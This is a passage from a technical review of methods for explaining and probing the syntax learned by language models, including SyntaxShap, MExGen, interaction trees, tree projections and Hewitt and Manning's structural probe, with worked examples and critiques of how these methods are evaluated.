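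Amara and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden words with random ones from the vocabulary. The ranking of the explainers stayed the same, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of the attention mask. But random words are just as unnatural as missing ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if the model's training also covered the kind of altered input used in the test, and ordinary next-word training doesn't cover such input.

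### The 22 ignored negations

Amara and colleagues also tested whether the explanations match what people expect. They collected 22 cases in which Mistral's prediction seemed to ignore a negation, such as "A father is not a father". If the model ignored "not", a reader would expect "not" to have a low importance score. But both versions of SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of the cases (at least 18 of the 22).

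They conclude that the model departs from human expectations, rather than the explanation. SyntaxShap had the best sufficiency scores on these sentences, so they trust its ranking and infer that a faithful explanation need not match human intuition. The general point is sound, and Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between their faithfulness results and how well explanations matched the words people had marked as important. For the 22 cases, however, the argument depends on a measure on which every rival method scores worse than random.

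The ranking may partly reflect where "not" is in the tree. It usually attaches directly to the main verb, on level 2, so in the weighted variant it keeps half its score, while an article below the subject keeps a third. The unweighted scores also depend on position, because words on different levels are scored through different comparisons. In "A father is not a", the verb "is" gets credit only for its effect as the sole visible word, while "not" also gets credit for its effect when "is" and "father" are visible. "Not" is also the second-to-last word of that input, and *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found that the words that matter most for next-word prediction cluster near the end of the preceding text, regardless of their meaning.

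A high score could also be correct without showing that the model understood the negation. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a single score mixes evidence about part of speech, number, tense and meaning. "Not" might make "father" more likely because it makes a certain kind of phrase more likely. They therefore explain why a model predicted one word instead of another, which here could be "father" instead of "stranger". The model may not have ignored the negation in this example at all, since "A father is not a father until he has held his child" makes sense.

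Amara and colleagues report the rank of the negation only for the 22 failures. If "not" ranked first just as often when Mistral handled the negation correctly, its rank would do little to explain the failures. Replacing "not" with another word, as in "A father is often a", would show how much of the score comes from the position alone.

### Phrases as units for longer texts

SyntaxShap explains the prediction of a single word after a short sentence. The paper excludes sentences with punctuation or more than 15 tokens, and it recommends the method only for English sentences without convoluted grammar because the parser, spaCy, is less reliable on other sentences. Most uses of language models, such as summarizing a news article, involve longer inputs and outputs. For these longer texts, researchers have used parsers mainly to split the text into units, and then scored each unit as a whole.

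In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) had already done this for sentiment classifiers. They took phrases from a constituency tree and treated each one as a single player in SHAP. An explanation took about three minutes on a laptop, compared with about an hour for ordinary word-level SHAP and two seconds for Partition. They judged the explanations' quality only by looking at examples.

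Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, extended the idea to summaries and answers to questions. Their framework, MExGen, first scores whole sentences of the input, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. It scores each unit by removing it, alone or with a few others, and measuring how much the output changes. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original output to measure the change. Otherwise, it compares the new text with the original.

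To find phrases, MExGen starts at the root of the dependency tree and makes each branch a phrase if it has at most ten words. It splits longer branches in the same way. In the chef sentence, this gives "The chef who ran to the store", "was" and "out of food". A second pass joins single words like "was" to a neighbour where possible. Unlike SyntaxShap, this procedure uses the links of the tree and keeps related words together.

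Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested comprehensiveness by removing the highest-scoring units until 20% of the text was gone and calculating the area under the curve of the resulting change, where a larger area is better. All three versions of MExGen beat Partition in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On news summaries by the small model DistilBART, the version based on Shapley values scored 13.8, the simplest version, which removes one unit at a time, scored 13.1, and Partition scored 9.4.

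These comparisons do not isolate the contribution of the parse. Partition differs from MExGen in both its units and its scoring algorithm. The other two comparisons, with a standard version of LIME and with rankings that the language models produced, used MExGen's units. The largest advantage over Partition, 57.0 against 38.5 for Llama 3 on question answering, came from an experiment that split sentences into single words rather than phrases. An ablation would repeat the test with the same sentences cut into random stretches of the same lengths as the phrases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not report one, and they left other ways of finding phrases, including constituency parsing, to future work.

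There is also little evidence for readability so far. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56.2% preferred explanations that split the important sentences into phrases and 43.8% preferred whole sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *CafGa* (2025), users grouped the words themselves, and people rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those from MExGen and Partition.

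Among other recent methods, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences, and *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) scores the concepts in a prompt. Testing by deletion is still difficult with these larger units. As the sentence-level paper notes, a language model can often produce a plausible text from memory after the relevant sentence is deleted, so a small change in the output does not prove that the sentence was unimportant.

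## Trees extracted from the network's own computation

LS-Tree and SyntaxShap start from a parser's tree. Other methods measure which words a network combines, build a tree from those measurements, and use a parser's tree only for comparison.

### From phrase scores to trees

These methods grew out of contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* to explain LSTMs. For a chosen phrase, it splits every number in the LSTM's running state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves other words. Much of an LSTM's computation is multiplication, and products are easy to split. Suppose the LSTM multiplies 0.5 by 0.5. In the first factor, 0.2 comes from the phrase and 0.3 from the rest of the sentence. In the second, 1.0 comes from the phrase and −0.5 from the rest. The phrase alone accounts for 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 of the product,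 which is 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 involves other words.

The LSTM's other functions don't split as neatly, so Murdoch and colleagues give each input its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The two parts always sum to the network's real output, but *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the phrase's share is only an approximation.

Unlike LS-Tree, contextual decomposition runs the network on the whole sentence, without blanking out any words. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because they mixed its effect with that of the words around it.

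*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced ACD, a method that turns these scores into trees. ACD starts with single words and extends phrases one neighbouring word at a time, first adding the words that raise a phrase's score the most. In "not very good", it first forms the very positive phrase "very good", then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative. The rise in score includes the new word's own effect, so a strongly positive word can join early even if it doesn't interact with the other words.

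HEDGE, which Chen and colleagues used to find the group "waste of good", works from the top down. It cuts the text where the two sides interact least, then cuts the pieces again until only single words remain. They also tried merging from the bottom up, but in "a waste of good performance" the bottom-up method joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree. They attribute this to errors in the interaction scores, which are larger when there are many small units and accumulate as the units merge.

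Neither group showed that the tree itself helps readers much. Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. On film reviews, the students beat chance with both ACD and plain contextual decomposition, with no significant difference between the two. They ranked ACD higher for how much it made them trust a model, but this does not show that they understood the model better. Chen and colleagues had nine people guess an LSTM's prediction from the highest-scoring word or phrase. The guesses matched the prediction for 89% of 100 reviews with HEDGE, 68% with ACD and 85% with LIME, which scores only single words.

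### The interaction benefit of "green hand"

In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built trees from Shapley values. Their measure, the interaction benefit, compares the value of a phrase as a single player with the values of its words as separate players:

B(S) = φ([S]) − Σ_{a∈S} φ(a)

Here φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the phrase S when its words always appear together. Each φ(a) is the Shapley value of a word a in S when the other words of S are absent.

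Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a novice. The scores below are invented examples of what a network might give the answer "novice". "He is a" counts as one unit to keep the example small.

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| he is a | 0 |
| green | 0.2 |
| hand | 0 |
| he is a green | 0.4 |
| he is a hand | 0.2 |
| green hand | 2 |
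| he is a green hand | 3 |

"Green hand" adds 2 on its own and 3 after "he is a", so its value is the average, 2.5. Without "hand", "green" adds 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3. Without "green", "hand" adds 0 or 0.2, which averages 0.1. The interaction benefit is 2.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.1. LS-Tree measures the same kind of departure from additivity, but this benefit is averaged over different amounts of visible context.

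The rest of the phrase must be left out because otherwise each word's Shapley value includes a share of the joint effect. In the full game with all three units, "green" and "hand" have Shapley values of 1.4 and 1.2. Subtracting these from 2.5 would give −0.1 and hide the interaction.

To build the tree, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly merge the two neighbours a and b with the highest value of

r(a, b) = |B_ab| / (|B_ab| + |B_left| + |B_right| + |φ_a| + |φ_b|)

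B_ab is the interaction between a and b, B_left and B_right are their interactions with their outer neighbours, and φ_a and φ_b are their own Shapley values. The ratio is high when two units affect the output mainly through their interaction. In the example, "he is a" and "green" have an interaction of 0.5. The ratio is 2.1/(2.1 + 0.5 + 1.4 + 1.2) = 0.40 for "green" and "hand", and 0.5/(0.5 + 2.1 + 0.4 + 1.4) = 0.11 for "he is a" and "green". "Green" and "hand" merge first because their ratio is higher.

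For larger phrases, B_ab is the benefit of the combined phrase minus the benefits of its two parts. The benefit of the whole sentence is 2.8, of which 2.1 belongs to "green hand", so the top node gets the remaining 0.7. Subtracting the benefits of the parts avoids the inflated scores of LS-Tree.

The rule uses absolute values, so it also detects words that make each other redundant. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,048 logical functions with known groups of inputs, joined by AND or by OR. Their trees recovered 98% of the groups on average, compared with 50% for HEDGE and 28% for random trees. HEDGE found nearly all the AND groups but none of the OR groups, because it cuts where the signed score is lowest. When either of two inputs is enough, the second adds nothing, so their interaction is negative and HEDGE splits them. Such pairs are common in reviews, where either "great" or "wonderful"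 may be enough to make a prediction positive.

The method has weaknesses on real text. Zhang and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from at least 1,000 samples, and the estimates were least stable for BERT. The rule also considers only neighbouring units, but at some stages of building the LSTM's trees, a pair further apart had a higher ratio in up to 19% of sentences, compared with at most 3% for BERT. Because the method hides words from the network, the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

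### What five networks grouped together

Zhang and colleagues trained five kinds of network to classify sentiment and to judge whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. The networks were BERT, an LSTM, a CNN, a transformer and ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs.

On the acceptability task, BERT usually combined noun phrases first and attached the subject almost last. The CNN tended to divide sentences into a subject, a verb phrase and a noun or adjective phrase. ELMo and the LSTM often formed small groups containing an article or preposition, such as "the earth" and "vacation in", though the latter is not a grammatical phrase. The transformer tended to merge neighbours one after another along the sentence. On the sentiment task, most networks joined words with opposite emotional tones early. In one review, "emotional" was positive alone, but its interaction with "inconsistent"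 made it negative and led to the correct prediction.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the trees with those of a parser. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, penalises both missing and spurious phrases:

| Tree | Acceptability | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
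| Left-branching | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Right-branching | 60.5 | 47.4 |

A right-branching tree groups each word with everything after it, as in "(red (apples (are delicious)))". The grouping doesn't depend on what the words mean, but it matches English well because English verbs and prepositions usually come before the words they combine with. None of the trees extracted from the networks matches English nearly as well, and several do no better than random trees. The transformer's score on acceptability is close to that of a left-branching tree, which is consistent with the transformer's tendency to merge words in sequence.

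### What a match or mismatch means

An interaction tree's agreement with a parser is evidence about the network because the two could have disagreed. An explanation that starts with the parser's tree provides no such evidence. LS-Tree, for example, would score 100 in the table above for every classifier, including a bag of words. *PE* criticises HEDGE and similar methods for neglecting syntax, but that neglect is an advantage when testing whether the network follows syntax by itself. The agreement still has to exceed that of a simple rule like right-branching. BERT's 36.1 on acceptability suggests that its interactions are related to phrases, but it is weak evidence for a full parse.

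A mismatch is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' logic differs greatly from human knowledge, but their trees show only how words combine to affect one output. A network could represent "in the theatre" as a phrase without using it to predict sentiment. The interactions among the phrase's words would then be close to zero, and small estimation errors would determine how they merge.

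The task may also favour groups that are not phrases. "Waste of good" explains a negative review better than the noun phrase "good performance", because the important fact is that "waste" reverses "good". The two BERT results fit this explanation. The same architecture agreed with the parser twice as well on acceptability, which depends on grammar, as on sentiment. (Zhang and colleagues report one network for each task, so some of the difference could be chance.)

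Other studies suggest that the best tree depends on the task. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained language models to predict a tree along with the words. Models with real parses did much better on grammar tests than models with trees that always branched left or right. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) extracted dependency trees from BERT and gave them to a sentiment classifier. These trees worked at least as well as a parser's trees, even though the two often differed.

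A mismatch would be informative if the extracted phrases also predicted the network's behaviour better than the parser's phrases did. The cohesion score of Chen and colleagues could measure this. It is the drop in predicted probability when the words of a phrase are scattered across the sentence. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare their phrases with HEDGE's, and theirs scored higher for all five networks. For BERT, their phrases scored 0.037 and HEDGE's 0.033, while for the LSTM the scores were 0.036 and 0.004. They did not run the same comparison with the parser's phrases.

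### Tree projections

Interaction trees depend on a network's output, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked at the activations in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. They asked how closely a transformer's computation matches that of a network that builds a sentence strictly from the bottom up, for example by combining "red" and "apples" and then combining the result with a larger phrase.

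In such a network, the vector for "red apples" depends only on those two words. Murty and colleagues therefore measure how much the rest of the sentence changes a phrase's vector. They add up the transformer's activations for the phrase's words in the full sentence, then block attention to all words outside the phrase and compute the vector again. Their measure is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is zero when they point in the same direction.

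The tree projection is the binary tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance. For "red apples are delicious", suppose the distances are 0.05 for "red apples", 0.10 for "are delicious", 0.40 for "apples are", 0.30 for "red apples are" and 0.35 for "apples are delicious". Single words are in every tree, and the full sentence has no outside context, so neither affects the choice. The five possible trees have these totals:

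| Tree | Total distance |
|---|---|
| ((red apples) (are delicious)) | 0.15 |
| (((red apples) are) delicious) | 0.35 |
| (red (apples (are delicious))) | 0.45 |
| ((red (apples are)) delicious) | 0.70 |
| (red ((apples are) delicious)) | 0.75 |

The projection is the tree at the top. The tree score is the average total over all trees minus the best tree's total, here 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. Subtracting from the average matters because a network that ignored context altogether would have a distance of zero for every tree. No grouping would be better than any other, so its tree score would be zero. For longer sentences, Murty and colleagues find a good tree by choosing the best cut at each step and estimate the average by sampling.

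The total distance is provably an upper limit on the error of the best bottom-up approximation. A large enough bottom-up network could output exactly the vector that the transformer computes for each phrase in isolation. Its error would then equal the total distance, so the best bottom-up network's error can't be larger. But the network in this proof could store a separate vector for each phrase. A small distance therefore shows that phrases are independent of their context, but not that the transformer has a general rule for combining them.

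#### Changes during training

Murty and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three tasks: translating artificial English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), carrying out nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET), and translating questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery). The part of the network that reads the input had two, four or six layers. The tree score rose during training in seven of eight models. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the projected trees also became more similar to the correct ones. The accuracy of a probe trained on the correct trees levelled off early, so it did not reflect much of this gradual change.

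As a check, they added noise to one word and measured how much the vector of another word changed. In six of eight models, the change was larger when both words were in the same phrase of the projected tree than when they were the same distance apart but in different phrases. When the phrases came from random trees, sharing a phrase made little difference. The result confirms that the projected trees reflect how information flows through the network, although the method chose the trees for nearly the same property.

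The match with the correct trees is less impressive than the rising curves suggest. These are the F1 scores on held-out sentences:

| Tree | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

The projections beat random trees on all three tasks, but they beat right-branching trees only on COGS, by 0.4 points. Murty and colleagues call the method unsupervised, and it can run without human trees. However, the correct trees helped these scores somewhat, because Murty and colleagues used them to choose the layer from which to block attention and the stage of training for this comparison.

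### Does a higher tree score predict generalisation?

A network that composes phrases independently of their context should handle familiar phrases in new combinations better. Murty and colleagues tested this on COGS and GeoQuery with a four-layer model, which they trained from five random starting points and saved at regular intervals. On both tasks, accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score, and with agreement with the correct trees, than with accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

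On COGS, the correlation between the tree score and accuracy on new combinations could partly reflect training time. Both rise as training continues, and any other quantity that keeps rising would also correlate with accuracy. The number of training steps would have been a useful baseline. The GeoQuery result is more convincing in this respect, because the four-layer model there was the one exception to the steady rise in tree score.

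In a follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared small language models of different depths. They trained the models on tasks such as turning statements into questions, where the training data fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which depends on the sentence's tree. Both rules work for "the chef can cook", but only the tree-based rule turns "the chef who has run can cook" into "can the chef who has run cook". The test sentences required the tree-based rule.

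The models learned the tree-based rule only long after their accuracy on ordinary sentences had levelled off. Stopping training when it levelled off would have left average accuracy on the new questions below 40%, but longer training brought it close to 90%. Models of medium depth succeeded most often and had the highest tree scores. They did not stand out on two other measures, the size of the weights and how narrowly attention focuses on a few words.

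The trees of all the models moved towards the human parse, even when the models failed to generalise. The successful models differed from the others in how closely their computation followed a tree, not in whether the best-fitting tree was correct. An extracted tree can therefore look right even when the network doesn't rely on it enough to apply the right rule. The evidence is limited, since Murty and colleagues plotted tree scores for only three model depths per task, and a correlation across depths doesn't show that tree-like computation causes better generalisation.

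### Models that learn only from words

Most of the networks above learned from labels or worked examples. When Murty and colleagues trained transformers only to fill in masked words on COGS and GeoQuery, the projected trees did not move closer to the correct ones. They suggest the datasets were too small, since GeoQuery has only 434 training examples.

BERT, which learned from billions of words, does somewhat better. Wu and colleagues masked one word, then also masked a second, and measured how much masking the second changed BERT's vector for the first. They repeated this for every pair of words and built trees from the resulting table, without training a probe. On standard news sentences, their constituency trees had an F1 score of 42.1, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. Despite the similar scores, the trees were quite different. BERT's were much better at finding noun phrases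 (44.6% against 25.0%) and much worse at finding verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%).

The training objective may matter, as well as the amount of text. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, found that interactions between words follow syntactic distance more closely in models that fill in masked words than in models that predict the next word.

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, extracted trees from ChatGPT's answers alone. They told it that a man named John says "she had" instead of "She had an idea", and asked how he would say another sentence, so ChatGPT had to guess the rule from one example. It deleted complete phrases more often than chance, as people did. On sentences with the same structure in English and Chinese, it did so in 87% of the English cases and 43% of the Chinese ones, compared with 93%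 and 97% for people. Different examples led it to delete different phrases from the same sentence, and Liu and colleagues assembled these into a tree. The method works on models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, but it can't show how the model arrives at the phrases.

Artificial grammars let researchers check a network against a tree that is correct by construction. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences from a grammar with three levels and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The error fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each step from how much of the tree a predictor would need to know. At first the transformers used only neighbouring symbols and the first few layers. Later, the middle layers encoded the most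 abstract parts of the tree, and the second half of the network refined the prediction.

The inside-outside algorithm, the best possible method for this task, also shows a limitation of tree projections. It builds candidate phrases from the bottom up, then uses the rest of the sentence to rule out those that don't fit. In the chef sentence, for example, it has to reject "the store was out of food" as a clause. A transformer that makes this correction must let context change its vectors for phrases. The tree score counts such changes as departures from a tree, so a network could score low because it parses ambiguous sentences well.

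## Reading a dependency tree from word vectors with the structural probe

Murty and colleagues extracted trees from transformers without training anything on annotated sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, by contrast, learns from annotated sentences where the activations might store a dependency tree, then predicts the trees of new sentences. Many later probes are variants of it.

### Distances after a linear map

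Hewitt and Manning hypothesize that part of the activation space encodes the tree. More precisely, they propose that there is one linear map, the same for every sentence, after which the squared distance between two words' vectors equals their distance in the tree. Distances between raw activations are unlikely to match the tree in this way, because the activations also have to encode meaning, position and much else.

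A linear map is a matrix B that turns an activation h into a new vector Bh, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of h. It can rotate the space, stretch it or discard parts of it. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one activation from the other, applies B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers.

Suppose that three words from the chef sentence had the invented activations (0, 0, 4) for "chef", (0, 1.73, 4) for "store" and (1, 0, 0) for "was". The third number separates nouns from verbs and has nothing to do with this sentence's tree. If B discards it, the distances change as follows:

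| Pair | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| store, was | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Before the map, "chef" is closest to the other noun. Afterwards, it is closest to its verb.

### Why the distance is squared

In "She gave him books", the verb is the head of the other three words, so the tree distance is 1 between "gave" and each dependent, and 2 between any two dependents. If "gave" is at the origin, (0, 0, 0), and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from "gave" to each dependent is 1. The squared distance between any two dependents is 1² + 1² = 2, so the squared distance equals the tree distance for all six pairs of words.

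Ordinary distances can't match this tree in any number of dimensions. "She" and "him" would each have to be 1 away from "gave" and 2 away from each other, which is possible only if they lie on opposite sides of "gave" on a straight line. "Books" would also have to lie opposite "She" for the same reason, which would put it on the same point as "him", at a distance of 0 instead of 2.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument above and extended it to all trees. Each link gets its own axis, and each word is placed one step from its head along the axis of the link between them. The path between two words that are m links apart then has m perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is m. A tree of n words fits exactly into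 n − 1 dimensions. No power of the distance lower than the square works for every tree.

A network could approximate the layout by adding a random step for each link, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. BERT's geometry departs from the ideal, in which every link has a squared length of 1. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's map to BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

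### Training the probe and drawing the tree

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on sentences from the Penn Treebank. Training adjusts B to minimise the gap between tree distances and predicted distances:

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d_T is the tree distance and n_s is the number of words in sentence s. A 30-word sentence has nine times as many word pairs as a 10-word sentence, so dividing by n_s² keeps long sentences from dominating.

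For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. These could be its predictions for "She gave him books":

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| She, gave | 1 | 0.8 |
| gave, him | 1 | 1.1 |
| him, books | 2 | 1.3 |
| gave, books | 1 | 1.5 |
| She, him | 2 | 2.1 |
| She, books | 2 | 2.2 |

The next step turns these distances into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link pairs of words from the closest to the furthest, skipping any pair that would close a loop. This links "She" to "gave", "gave" to "him" and "him" to "books". The correct link between "gave" and "books" comes next, but it is skipped because it would close a loop.

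The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree. Here it is two out of three, or 67%. The score doesn't depend on the direction of a link, because the distance from "She" to "gave" is the same as the distance from "gave" to "She".

To recover the direction of each link, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe with its own matrix. It predicts a word's depth from the squared length of its mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖². In the example, "gave" should have a squared length of 0 and the other words a squared length of 1. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and in any link the deeper word depends on the shallower one.

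### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested both probes on ELMo, two sizes of BERT and four baselines. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of distances or depths, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root identified | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
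| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of those word vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM on those word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

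The probe works best on layers in the middle of BERT or just beyond it, both in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and in BERT-large, which has 24. It also needs few dimensions to recover the tree. BERT-large's word vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but letting B map them to more than 64 or 128 did not improve the trees.

UUAS counts every link equally, so common and easy links dominate the score. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) computes it separately for each grammatical relation. In the paper's development sentences, four relations account for 42% of all links: article to noun, preposition to the word it modifies, noun to its preposition, and noun to noun in compounds. Links to adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", account for less than 1%, so a probe could miss all of them and lose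 less than one point of UUAS.

The probe recovered adverbial clauses worst. It did best on links such as the one between "was" and "eaten" in a passive verb. Across 42 relations in BERT-base, three quantities explained about 74% of the variation in the score: the average distance between the two words in the sentence, the spread of that distance, and the variety of words that can be the head. Greater distance and more varied heads lowered the score. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the network's representation of syntax is not fully abstract, since an abstract relation should not depend on which words fill it. Some of the difficulty may come from the probe instead of the network.

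The companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows how a tree can be partly right. It adds more and more plural attractors between a subject and its verb, and the probe on BERT-large keeps the two close together each time. But the full trees contain errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

### What the baselines rule out

A probe might itself learn to predict the trees from any vectors that identify the words. The baselines test this by giving the probe useful information but no learned syntax.

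The chain, which links each word to the next, scores 48.9% because nearly half the links in English dependency trees join neighbouring words. A network that encoded only word order could do as well. ELMo's word vectors contain no information about order or context, and the probe recovers only 26.8% of the links from them. It still finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb. Averaging each word's vector with those of its neighbours, using weights that halve with each word of distance, scores only slightly higher than the chain.

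The untrained LSTM is the strongest baseline. It has the same architecture as ELMo's first layer and mixes information from the whole sentence, but its weights are random. Its trees mostly differ from the chain in simple ways. Training the LSTM on text raises the UUAS from 59.8% to 77.0%, so the 17-point gain must come from what ELMo learned. The effect of training is harder to isolate for BERT, because it has a different architecture and Hewitt and Manning did not test a version with random weights.

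These results fit what a linear map can do. B transforms each word's vector separately. In the tree for "The chef who helped the waiter left", the distance between "chef" and "left" is 1, but in the tree for "The waiter who helped the chef left", it is 3. If the vectors did not depend on context, B would map each of these two words to the same point in both sentences, and the predicted distance would be wrong for at least one sentence. The network therefore has to encode the difference in the vectors before B is applied.

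But the probe is not limited to reading off a finished tree. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² = ‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)

The last term multiplies features of one word by features of the other. If the activations encode word class and position, training can find a B that puts articles close to nearby nouns. A full-size B for BERT-large has about a million weights, enough to encode many such rules. A high UUAS shows that a simple procedure can build most of the tree from information in the activations, but not that the network itself has built one.

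Hewitt and Manning accept that a probe with several layers would almost certainly parse better. They chose a linear probe to test the stricter hypothesis that a single distance measure fits every pair of words.

### Types and directions from angles

The structural probe gives the same tree for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", apart from the swapped nouns, and nothing in the tree marks which noun is the subject. In the ideal geometry, each link is a step in some direction, and that direction can carry information. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the direction encodes the type of relation.

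Their polar probe is also a single linear map. Its training loss combines two terms, L_S + λL_A, with λ = 10. The first is the loss for tree distances. The second applies only to pairs of words that are linked in the tree. If s and s′ are the difference vectors of two links, L_A is the average of

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if not. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so all subject links should line up, at right angles to all object links.

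After training, the average direction of each link type is its prototype. Suppose the prototype for subjects is (1, 0), pointing from dependent to head, and the one for objects is (0, 1). If subtracting "chases" from "cat" gives (−0.9, 0.1) after the map, the link is almost parallel to the subject prototype and almost perpendicular to the object prototype, so the probe labels it a subject link. Because the first coordinate is negative, the vector points from head to dependent, which makes "chases" the head.

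The two goals can conflict. In "big red apple", both adjectives depend on "apple" through the same relation. If both links had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "red" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree, so the probe can satisfy both goals only approximately. In practice this does little harm, since its UUAS on the language model Llama 2 matched that of the structural probe.

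Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their polar probe on English web text with Universal Dependencies and tested it on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured how well the angle between two links distinguishes pairs of the same type from pairs of different types, using AUC, where 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and a polar probe on a network with random weights 50%. The raw activations scored 80% without any probe, probably because words of the same class cluster together, so subtracting a noun's vector from a verb's gives a similar direction in many sentences. The polar probe therefore improves on the raw activations by 15 percentage points, and some of that gain may also reflect word classes.

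A stricter measure, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if the words, the type and the direction are all correct. This score was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral. The Llama 2 result was nearly twice the structural probe's, though the structural probe isn't trained to represent type or direction. The polar space worked best with 128 dimensions, close to what Hewitt and Manning found for distances alone.

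Diego-Simón and colleagues also looked at 100 artificial sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the polar space, the words of the main clause kept nearly the same arrangement whether the relative clause was absent, short or long. This suggests that the code does not depend only on a word's position in the sentence.

### Other shapes and other languages

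Other researchers changed the map or the space. Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček split B into a rotation and a separate scaling of each dimension, which makes it easier to see which dimensions encode a property. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) still learns a distance but uses a map that can bend the space. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) measures distances in a curved space, where the available room grows quickly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. It argues that flat probes may underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes. That is possible, but a more flexible probe can also do more of the parsing itself.

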